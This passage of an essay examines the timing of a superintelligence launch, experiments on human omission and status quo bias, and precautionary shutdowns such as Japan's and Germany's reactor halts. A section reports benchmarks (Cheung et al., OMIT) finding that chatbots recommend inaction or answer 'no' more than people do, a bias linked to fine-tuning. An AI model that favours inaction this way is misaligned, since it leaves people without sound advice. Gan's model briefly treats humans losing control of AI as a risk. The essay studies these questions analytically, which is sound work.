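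All these results depend on how much safety research achieves, which nobody knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who has to set the rules before finding out. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of humans irreversibly losing control of AI, but without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up. In Gan's main scenario, which uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

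To meet the cap, safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be. This takes about 17 months if the research is as productive as Gan's scenario assumes and the developer devotes all its computing power to it. Development can last at most 30 months in total. If safety research is only half as productive, no policy can meet both the cap and that deadline.

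Gan proposes that the developer do nothing but safety research at first and then develop the system at the usual pace. Computing power quadruples every year in this scenario, so if the developer starts a year late, research that would have taken half of its computing power takes only an eighth. The developer can use the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which this plan satisfies both limits, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

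Gan's developer therefore does much of its safety work at the start, while Bostrom's pauses at the end. This is partly because Bostrom's models place all the danger from AI at the launch, so developers lose nothing by hurrying until then, whereas Gan also counts the danger from each earlier system. Research near the end may be more productive, but it comes too late to prevent a catastrophe caused by one of those earlier systems.

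### How the answer changes when future people count

The best launch date also depends on whose interests count. We can see this in a simpler model that ignores the value of the years before the launch and picks the date that gives people the best chance of being alive after a successful one. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this kind that Binder published in 2021. Bostrom's own model leads to the same rule if life after the launch is infinitely good.

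Let *b* be the yearly background risk, *P*₀ the risk of catastrophe if we launch today, and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If we launch after *t* years, the chance of success is

e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *P*₀·e^(−*kt*))

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Let *P* be the launch risk at any given time. Waiting a little longer reduces the first factor at a rate *b* and increases the second at a rate *kP*/(1 − *P*). We should wait until these rates are equal, which happens when

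*P* = *b*/(*b* + *k*)

Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and falls by 5% a year. On an impersonal view, nearly everything of value lies in the future, and only extinction would destroy all of it. The background risk is therefore the risk of extinction from other causes, say 0.1% a year. By the formula, we should launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 2%, which takes about 46 years. On a person-affecting view, what matters is whether people now alive will live to see the launch, so the background risk is their own death rate. At Bostrom's 2.5% a year, launching is worthwhile at any risk below 33%, so we should launch now, at 20%.

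| | Humanity survives to enjoy a successful launch | An average person alive today does |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80% | 80% |
| Launch in 46 years | 94% | 31% |

People who hold the two views can agree about every fact in this example and still disagree by nearly half a century about when to launch. Their answers could be closer if the facts were different. If the risk of extinction from other causes were above 1.25% a year, someone with an impersonal view should also launch at once. If we replace Bostrom's death rate with the actual figure of just under 0.8%, someone with a person-affecting view should wait about eight years, or a little less as people age.

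Bostrom reached a very different conclusion on the impersonal view in his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste". As he now summarises it, even very long delays in technological development can in theory be best if they reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The two works are compatible because they count different people. But a reader who based policy on the 2026 paper alone would ignore what Bostrom once treated as the main consideration.

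In Bostrom's models the danger comes all at once and we choose when to face it, whereas the economist Charles Jones (2024) spreads the danger over time in "The A.I. Dilemma". In Jones's model, as Bostrom describes it, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries the same risk of extinction every year, and a planner who wants to maximise total welfare chooses how long to run it. The best length of time depends greatly on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. If AI also reduces death rates, the planner should accept a much higher total risk.

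Suppose that no amount of wealth could make a year of life more than 25% better than it is now. Then nobody should accept more than a 20% risk of death to become richer. But someone who values each year of life equally should accept a risk of up to 90% for a life ten times as long. The argument for accepting high risks from AI therefore depends largely on whether AI would greatly extend our lives, and on whether people value the later centuries as much as the next few decades.

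### Häggström's criticisms

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), criticizes Bostrom for considering only people who are alive today. Bostrom says that he has left the impersonal view for later work, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and answer critics by saying that he was only working out the consequences of one view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to study first, since a superintelligence might kill everyone before he gets to the impersonal view.

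In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that when ethics is complicated it helps to examine one part at a time. That method is reasonable, but he sometimes claims more than it supports. For example, he writes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, when it is appropriate only if we leave out everyone who might live after us.

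One critic in the same discussion pointed out that earlier generations could have used this reasoning to gamble everything on a small chance of immortality. If they had, we probably wouldn't exist. Someone with a strict person-affecting view can reply that nobody would have missed us, but most people will find this hard to accept.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* gives a different reason to focus on the present. It argues that we can predict only short-term consequences with any reliability, so we should be very reluctant to impose "massive, concrete harms" on people alive today for the sake of speculative benefits in the distant future. This is a good objection to elaborate plans for the next million years, but it is much weaker when the danger is extinction, because we can predict fairly confidently that if everyone dies there will be no later generations.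 The harms of delay are also partly speculative, since they depend on the prediction that superintelligence would save people who would otherwise die.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks most would be appalled to be asked. He regards it as paternalism to overrule them on the grounds that they would want to take the gamble if they thought about it clearly.

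Bostrom notes that grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He suspects that these wishes roughly cancel out. They may do so among people now alive, but Häggström replies that he also cares about generations not yet born, who cannot want an earlier launch for his sake. The preferences of existing people can therefore favour delay even if future people have no moral claims of their own.

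Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient can decide for himself whether to have an operation and still want someone to work out the risks. We can likewise study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide on it. But because the models leave that question open, they can't justify a launch by themselves, just as a doctor who has shown that an operation would lengthen her patient's life still needs his permission.

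### Killing 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that would die at launch. One reader turned this into an objection. In the simple model, a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years of life is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first launch monstrous. But if we care even slightly about future generations, the second is worse, because survivors of the first could have children and rebuild. So if we reject the first, we should reject the second too.

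The objection also applies to the timing models, with less extreme numbers. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. The corresponding choice would be to kill about a third of humanity so that the rest could live much longer.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that the model leaves out a great deal, some of which he includes later. He also says in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because trying to impose a pause could backfire. This is a fair answer to anyone who quotes the 97% figure as a recommendation, but it doesn't address the objection to the timing models, in which a 32% chance that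 everyone dies is still no worse than the certain death of 32% of people.

He added that some people care about equality of outcomes as well as equality of chances. If a lottery decides who dies, everyone has the same chance beforehand, but some die and others live for centuries. If the launch kills everyone, they all share the same fate. The difference is real, but it is a strange reason to prefer the gamble, which usually produces equality by killing everyone.

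Bostrom's other reply was that killing a random part of the population may be different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally good. This is the distinction between doing and allowing harm that Foot and Quinn defend. It may help a government that fails to stop the developers, but it is much less useful to the developers, who would launch the superintelligence themselves. The models also treat a death from a failed launch as no worse than a death from old age during a delay, so if it is worse to kill people than to let them die, developers who follow these models will launch too early.

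## What experiments show about preferring inaction

Bostrom's models leave out the distinction many people draw between harm they cause and harm they allow. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tried to measure how much that distinction affects people's judgements. Other experiments measure how strongly people prefer the status quo. Most of this work uses *vignettes*, short invented stories that end in a question.

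### A tennis player keeps quiet

John, the best player at his club, will face the professional Ivan Lendl in the final of a tennis tournament. The two men have dinner the night before. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it, and he hopes that a stomach ache will keep Ivan awake. In one ending, John recommends the house dressing and Ivan orders it. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Either way, Ivan falls ill and John wins.

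In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked people to rate John's morality in each ending, from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100 (as immoral as possible in that situation). Baron and Ritov report that ten of the 33 subjects thought he behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet. If those ten had picked an ending at random, they would all have agreed only about once in 500 times. But the other 23 saw no moral difference, so the story doesn't show that most people judge acts more harshly than omissions.

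Spranca and colleagues wrote the endings so that John knows and wants the same thing in each. They also told subjects that Ivan would have changed his order if warned, so John could have prevented the illness just by speaking. Subjects saw the endings side by side. If they had read only one, they might have assumed that John wanted to win more badly when he spoke up than when he kept quiet.

People who judged omissions less harshly also tended to say that omissions don't cause the harm. Spranca and colleagues reply that what matters is whether John could have changed the outcome, and he could. That doesn't prove the ten subjects were mistaken, because someone who accepts Foot's distinction between doing and allowing harm could give the same ratings.

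In another of their experiments, the preference for inaction is harder to defend morally. A patient risked brain damage from either a disease or its treatment. In some cases the disease carried a 15% risk and the treatment 20%, and in others the reverse. At both levels of risk, subjects rated leaving the disease alone more highly than giving a treatment with the same risk. A patient who makes this choice for herself can't wrong anybody else, so it is hard to see what would justify the difference.

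### Vaccines that sometimes kill

In 1990 Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine could prevent the flu but would kill some children. Subjects named the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone concerned only with the child's survival should accept any rate below 10. Most people answered well below 9. The reluctant ones accepted about 5 on average, and some subjects would accept no risk at all.

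A parent who will accept at most 5 vaccine deaths per 10,000 children will refuse a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000, leaving her child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying from the disease. If the parents of a million children did this, about 400 more children would die. Because the same child faces both risks, Baron's argument that omission bias defeats people's own goals applies directly. We have much better grounds for calling this an error than for criticising the ten people who condemned John's recommendation.

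Loss aversion could explain the average answer. Suppose a parent counts deaths from the flu and deaths from the vaccine separately, and gives a loss twice the weight of an equal gain. If the vaccine prevents 10 flu deaths per 10,000 children but kills *v*, she weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 2*v*, so she will vaccinate only if *v* is below 5. As Baron and Ritov point out, loss aversion can't explain the people who accepted no risk, unless they gave no weight to the lives saved.

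Ritov and Baron also changed the story to make deaths caused by the vaccine harder to distinguish from deaths caused by the flu. People were much less reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. They were also less reluctant when the vaccine killed nobody but failed to protect some children, who then died of the flu. If 5 in 10,000 vaccinated children die, each child's risk is the same whether the vaccine kills those children or fails to protect them. Parents who accept the vaccine that fails but refuse the one that kills therefore care about how a child might die as well as whether the child dies.

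Baron and Ritov repeated the experiment with 41 people, who gave the probability that they would vaccinate at four different death rates from the vaccine. The flu again killed 10 in 10,000.

| Deaths per 10,000 vaccinated children | People who put their chance of vaccinating below 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% |
| 5 | 34.1% |
| 9 | 51.2% |
| 13 | 75.6% |

About a third of these people would probably have refused a vaccine half as dangerous as the flu. At 13 deaths, when refusing was the safer choice, 12% would probably have vaccinated anyway. So some people may have misread the question or answered carelessly, which could also explain some of the refusals at 1 death.

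Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, looked for the same pattern in decisions about a real vaccine. They sent 200 questionnaires about whooping cough to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine. Of the 103 people who replied, 43 had not vaccinated their children or said they would not. These 43 were more likely to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating, which is an ordinary reason to refuse. But they also showed more omission bias on test questions than other parents with the same beliefs about the danger.

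This makes it more likely that the bias affects what parents do. However, readers of such a magazine are an unusual group, and about half didn't reply. A parent who had already refused the vaccine for some other reason might also have answered the test questions in a way that defended her decision.

### Keeping the existing state

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the term "status quo bias" in 1988. They gave students a questionnaire with eight choice problems, and *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) reports that 486 people completed it. In one problem, a person who has inherited a large sum must choose between several investments. Some students read that the inheritance came as cash, and others that much of it was already in one of those investments. More students chose an investment when they read that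 much of the money was already in it.

Psychologists repeated four of these problems in *Revisiting status quo bias* (2021) and found strong support for the bias in the three about budgets, investments and college jobs. They found little support for it in the fourth, about the colour of a car. Nebel uses the car example to argue against economists who call the bias irrational.

A preference for the existing investment needn't be a mistake. The heir may assume the relative who chose it had a good reason, just as an official may assume last year's budget reflects some thought. This defence doesn't work when people know the starting point was arbitrary, as with the mugs and chocolate bars. A better defence in that case is that people are fond of what they already have.

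Bostrom and Ord also describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose between six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with the more reliable supply, 60.2% preferred their current service, and only 5.7% wanted the other group's service at a price 30% lower. Of the customers with the less reliable supply, 58.3% preferred their current service, and only 5.8% wanted to pay 30% more for the other group's.

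If the two groups had similar needs, many customers would have chosen differently had they started with the other supply. But nobody assigned customers to their supply at random. People who often lose power may have bought candles and gas cookers, and a firm that can't tolerate power cuts may have chosen a location where the supply is reliable. Either would be a good reason to keep the supply they had. The survey shows that real customers strongly preferred their existing supply, but we can't tell how much of that preference is an error.

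### When keeping things as they are takes work

In all these studies, doing nothing preserves the existing state, so someone who keeps her old investments may be attached to them or may dislike taking a step that could turn out badly. To separate these explanations, Ritov and Baron (1992) wrote stories in which the existing state would disappear unless somebody acted, like the village that stays dry only if the council raises the river bank. The psychologist Maurice Schweitzer ran similar experiments soon afterwards.

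| The choice | What people preferred |
|---|---|
| Keeping the existing state requires action, and giving it up doesn't | Giving it up (Ritov and Baron) |
| Both options require action, and one of them keeps the existing state | No clear preference (Ritov and Baron); the existing state (Schweitzer) |
| Both options lead to something new, and one of them requires no action | Not acting (both) |

Ritov and Baron concluded that status quo bias was largely a result of omission bias. Schweitzer's results suggest that the two biases are separate effects, and later experiments by Baron and Ritov partly support him. In one of these, subjects imagined having a pension fund that would continue unless they ticked a box to switch. In some versions, the fund's interest rate was about to change, so they could keep earning 8% only by switching. Subjects rated each option from −100 to 100. Options that kept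 the current rate scored about 8 points higher than options that changed it but had the same result. In a similar story about unemployment, the difference was about 7 points.

These effects are small and didn't always appear. When 89 people rated treatments for high cholesterol, they showed omission bias but not status quo bias. On balance, 44% favoured omissions and 22% favoured acts. But when they had to choose between their present medicine and a new one, with no option of doing nothing, 30% favoured the present medicine and 25% the new one, a difference that could easily be chance.

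People who seem attached to the existing state are sometimes just using it to predict what will happen. In one vaccine scenario, people were more willing to vaccinate when the flu had killed more children the year before, although the researchers had told them exactly how many it would kill next year. Baron and Ritov put similar questions to another 29 people and asked them to explain their answers. Sixteen showed the effect, and six of those said that last year's deaths made the flu seem more or less dangerous. They were wrong to use last year's figure when they had an accurate forecast. But outside an experiment nobody has a perfect forecast, and last year's figure is often the best evidence available.

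The most consistent finding in these experiments is that people judge an act harshly when it leads to the worse of two outcomes. In one story, two investors each earned 6,000 shekels and learned they could have earned 10,000. One had switched companies, and the other had considered switching but decided not to. Of 62 students, 42 thought the one who hadn't switched would feel better, and 19 chose the one who had. When the investors got the better outcome instead, 36 thought the one who had switched would feel better, and 24 chose the one who hadn't.

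People may therefore attach more importance to the results of acts, good or bad, than to the results of omissions, without always preferring inaction. Baron and Ritov did find a general preference for omissions in some of their experiments, but they said they didn't know why it occurred.

These results don't show that people are usually too cautious, because omission bias would also make an official slow to raise the river bank.

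### How many people prefer inaction

Connolly and Reb (2003) argue in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* that the vaccine experiments showed neither a general reluctance to vaccinate nor that such a reluctance would be a bias. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the disease and the vaccine were equally dangerous. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. If most people had a strong omission bias, most would be expected to refuse.

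Connolly and Reb attribute the earlier results partly to how the questions were asked. Naming the highest acceptable death rate is an odd task, and someone who wants to sound careful may give a low number. They found that such problems could make most people appear to oppose vaccination when they didn't.

People may refuse a vaccine because they want to avoid regret, rather than because they prefer inaction. Some subjects expected to feel terrible if they vaccinated a child and the child died, while others expected to feel terrible if they didn't vaccinate and the child caught the disease. People tended to choose whichever option they expected to regret less, and few mentioned acting or not acting when they explained their choice. We therefore can't predict what people will choose just by knowing which option requires action. Still, refusing a vaccine that is safer than the disease exposes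 the child to a greater risk, even if the motive is to avoid regret.

In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) replied with new experiments that used methods they considered appropriate and again found omission bias. They also found a small preference for whatever option was normal, but it couldn't explain the omission bias. They conceded that some people show the opposite tendency, *action bias*, and that omission bias depends largely on whether harm is caused directly or indirectly rather than on action as such. They argued that omission bias would still be a problem even if only a substantial minority had it.

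I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but a minority matters more in some decisions than in others. If a fifth of parents refuse a vaccine, a very contagious disease can keep spreading. If a fifth of voters have omission bias, they will decide a referendum only when it is close. A single official with this bias who licenses drugs could delay every application, whatever most people think. So we can infer little about a decision from the average person's bias until we know who makes the decision and how.

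Regret can also favour action. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, review experiments in which people imagined someone making a decision after an earlier loss. The loss created an expectation that he would respond. If things then went badly again, people's tendency to expect more regret after action than after inaction weakened or even reversed. A government that has just handled one epidemic badly may face similar expectations when the next one begins.

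### A replication and a meta-analysis

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, reused the tennis story and another from the same experiment, about a witness who either lies to the police or withholds the truth. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 313 Americans online. Unlike Spranca and colleagues, they showed each person only one ending of each story. Critics had suspected that the original effect appeared only when people could compare an act with an omission.

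Again, people who read about the act judged the behaviour more immoral than people who read about the omission, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. They also held the actor more responsible, by 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen person who read about the act gives a harsher rating than one who read about the omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

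Changing the design removed one problem but brought back another, because people also judged the acts to be more intentional. Spranca and colleagues had tried to prevent this inference by showing the endings together. Someone who thinks John wanted to hurt Ivan more when he spoke has an ordinary reason to judge him more harshly. The replication therefore confirms that people judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions, but it is weaker evidence that they do so when everything else is equal.

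Jamison and colleagues expected people to think that John would regret acting more than keeping quiet, but participants thought he would regret keeping quiet more, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Participants also attributed less regret to someone who seemed to have intended the harm. These results don't tell us much about worried parents, because John wanted Ivan to be ill, while a parent hopes that nothing will happen to the child.

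*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covering 49 results from 21 samples. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. By the same conversion as before, people would judge the act more harshly in 62% of comparisons, though the true figure could be from about 54% to 71%. The range is wide because there are few studies and their findings differ.

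Journals may also have published experiments that found the effect more readily than those that did not, which would make the average too high. Some tests indicated such a bias, but the effect remained after most of the corrections for it. Yeung and colleagues also found stronger effects on judgements of morality and blame than on decisions.

### From stories to public policy

If the bias affects blame more than choice, the experiments are a better guide to how the public will judge an official than to what the official would prefer. This supports part of the argument that regulators delay drugs because they expect more blame for deaths they caused than for deaths they failed to prevent. But the experiments don't measure how strong that pressure is, and we can't infer from a difference of 0.45 standard deviations in ratings of a tennis player whether refusing the heart drug would be safer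 for the regulator's career.

In one of Baron and Ritov's stories, subjects imagined being a government official who could change a trade policy or leave it alone, and who knew how much unemployment would follow in either case. Subjects who rated the options separately showed no clear overall preference for leaving the policy alone. In another group, which compared two officials directly, 43% favoured the one who had left the policy alone and 20% the one who had changed it. Because the results depended on how the question was asked, we should hesitate to predict from either version how a ministry will behave.

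Vignettes also give people information that officials rarely have. A parent in the flu story knows exactly how many children the vaccine will kill and how many it will save. A regulator has only estimates, which may come from a company with money at stake. If she hesitates to approve a drug that looks slightly safer than the disease, she may be allowing for undiscovered side effects. She may then appear to have omission bias even though she has a much better reason for hesitating.

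Spranca and colleagues think omission bias comes from overusing a sensible rule, that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Outside the stories used in their experiments, people who cause harm by acting usually have worse intentions than people who fail to prevent it, and omissions often result from ignorance. An experimenter can show that people apply the rule where these differences are absent. Whether an official should give up the rule depends on whether the differences are also absent from her decision.

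### Language models and mirrored frames

Large language models learn from human writing, and researchers have tested whether they show human biases. The evidence on status quo bias is fairly limited. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane et al., 2025) cites work by Horton that found a human-like status quo bias in models. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for status quo bias and three other biases. On average, a cue designed to trigger one of these four biases moved the models' answers by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

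*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that small changes in how a choice is presented affected AI models far more than humans, sometimes improving their decisions and sometimes worsening them. One such change was to make an option the default, according to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*.

Researchers have studied omission bias in language models more closely. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans. They used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicted with the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended inaction, and did so more often than people.

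Baron and Goodwin (2020) explain in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that standard moral dilemmas pit a harmful act with better consequences against a moral rule that forbids it. Someone who refuses to act may therefore be following the rule rather than avoiding action. However, Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the AI models studied by Cheung and colleagues favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

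The gap was especially large in questions about helping others. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a job they hate but that helps many people. Staying is the altruistic choice and requires no change. The four models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing, but only about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

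The models also tended to answer "no". Cheung and colleagues asked about the same behaviour in opposite ways, for example whether someone would be wrong to do something and whether they would be wrong not to do it. The wording changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. In everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit, the models again showed both biases, while the 491 human participants showed neither. This is another sign that omission bias in people depends heavily on the scenario.

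Cheung and colleagues traced the models' biases to *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a system for predicting text into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the version without this training and a third version that researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments showed neither. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that companies may have created the biases while trying to make their chatbots behave well.

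A direct way to detect a preference for inaction is to describe the same choice in two *mirrored frames*, which swap the outcome that follows from not acting. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who has hit and badly injured a deer. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely.

| Description | If the driver answers "no" | If the driver answers "yes" |
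|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting for permission. Will you have him kill the deer? | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |
| The friend is about to kill the deer. Will you stop him? | The deer dies quickly | The deer goes on suffering |

A driver who wants the deer to die quickly should answer "yes" and then "no". Two "no" answers show that the driver prefers not to act, whatever happens to the deer, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. They count two "yes" answers as action bias.

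Lee and colleagues built OMIT, a benchmark of 218 such pairs. They started with 680 difficult moral choices and had a language model answer them from the point of view of each of five moral theories. They kept a choice only if at least one theory consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. They then tested thirteen models.

| Model | Inaction in both frames | Action in both frames | Same outcome in both frames |
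|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
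| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

The first column has to be compared with the second, because a model with no preference that answered by tossing a coin would choose inaction in both frames a quarter of the time and action in both frames equally often. Ten of the thirteen models lean towards inaction, some very strongly, while Gemini-2.0-Flash, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o lean towards action. In each of the three families with a smaller and a larger model, the larger one chose inaction in both frames less often. None of these models is among the strongest now available.

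The rates also depend on the choice of questions. For the first eight models that Lee and colleagues tested, the average rate of inaction in both frames was about 30% on the OMIT pairs but only about 17% on a random sample of all the pairs they wrote. GPT-4o's low score is surprising because it was one of the four models in which Cheung and colleagues found a strong preference for inaction. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgements.

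Another weakness of OMIT, which Cheung and colleagues' results show to be serious, is that "no" means not acting in every question. A model that tends to say "no" will therefore appear to have omission bias. To tell the two apart, half the questions would need to make "yes" the answer that requires no action, for example by asking whether the driver will let the friend carry on.

Even a real preference for inaction in both frames isn't always an error. A driver who thinks he shouldn't order a killing and shouldn't interfere with his friend can answer "no" twice without contradicting himself. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't show either action or inaction to be morally better. But they describe a model that advises a patient to have an operation if it is already scheduled and not to arrange it if it isn't. The patient's illness and the risks of surgery are the same in both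 cases, so at least one piece of advice is probably bad for the patient.

Lee and colleagues then tried four instructions that might make the first eight models more consistent.

| Instruction to the model | Inaction in both frames | Action in both frames | Same outcome in both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
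| Answer, argue for the opposite, then answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, then answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step halved how often the models chose inaction in both frames, but only half of that reduction made their answers more consistent. In the other half, they chose action in both frames instead. Imagining the reversed default made the models much less consistent, although this instruction draws attention to the problem most directly. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already given a tentative answer may use the later steps to defend it. The instructions that helped made the model reason about the moral question before it answered "yes" or "no".

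## What happened when activities were halted as a precaution

Officials, unlike the subjects of these experiments, have to guess what will happen if nobody acts, but we can sometimes check their guesses years later. Japan and Germany shut down nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and many European governments suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021. In the early 1960s, the US drug regulator kept the sedative thalidomide off the market.

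### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity. Japanese reactors must stop for inspection about every thirteen months, so the government didn't have to order most of the other reactors to close. They stayed shut by default after their inspections because the authorities approved hardly any restarts, and by May 2012 no reactor was running. Demand for electricity continued, so power companies burned more imported gas, oil and coal, and raised their prices by as much as 38% in some regions.

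*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because electricity prices rose after Japan shut down its nuclear plants. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. People used less electricity as it became more expensive, and more of them died in very cold weather. The estimate is at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of the population. If people elsewhere responded in the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600.

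Neidell and colleagues conclude that the halt contributed to more deaths than the accident did. Radiation killed few people, if any, but about 1,200 died because of the evacuation, many of them old or already ill. The evacuation was also a precaution, so most of the deaths in both totals came from attempts to avoid radiation.

To judge whether the halt was a mistake, we need to compare the deaths from higher prices with the deaths in future accidents that the halt prevented, since closing the other reactors couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened. If higher prices caused 4,600 deaths in four years, the halt would have had to prevent about one accident as deadly as Fukushima every year to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Even if we count only the deaths in the 21 cities, it would have had to prevent one every four years. Japan had run dozens of reactors for decades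 and had one such accident, so the halt still seems to have done more harm than good, unless the tsunami had exposed a far greater danger than we would expect from that record.

The estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, and counting them would make the halt look worse. But the government could have kept the reactors shut and helped old people pay for heating, so some of the deaths resulted from how Japan shared out the cost of the halt, rather than from the halt alone.

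### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Stopping Germany's reactors required government action. A 2002 law would have closed them all by about 2022, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by twelve years on average. A few months later, after the Fukushima accident, the government reversed its decision, and parliament voted to close eight reactors at once and the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023. The default depends on which plan we start from. Germany gave up many years of nuclear power compared with the 2010 plan, but mainly closed its older reactors sooner than it would have under the 2002 law.

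Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, treated keeping the reactors running after 2011 as the default. They trained a machine-learning model on data from German power plants between 2010 and 2019 to predict each plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then ran the model with and without the closed reactors. Deschenes explains in *Out of phase* that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables.

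Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of the nuclear phase-out at €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of their work had estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year and a total cost of $12 billion, so the result is sensitive to the method. They say policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

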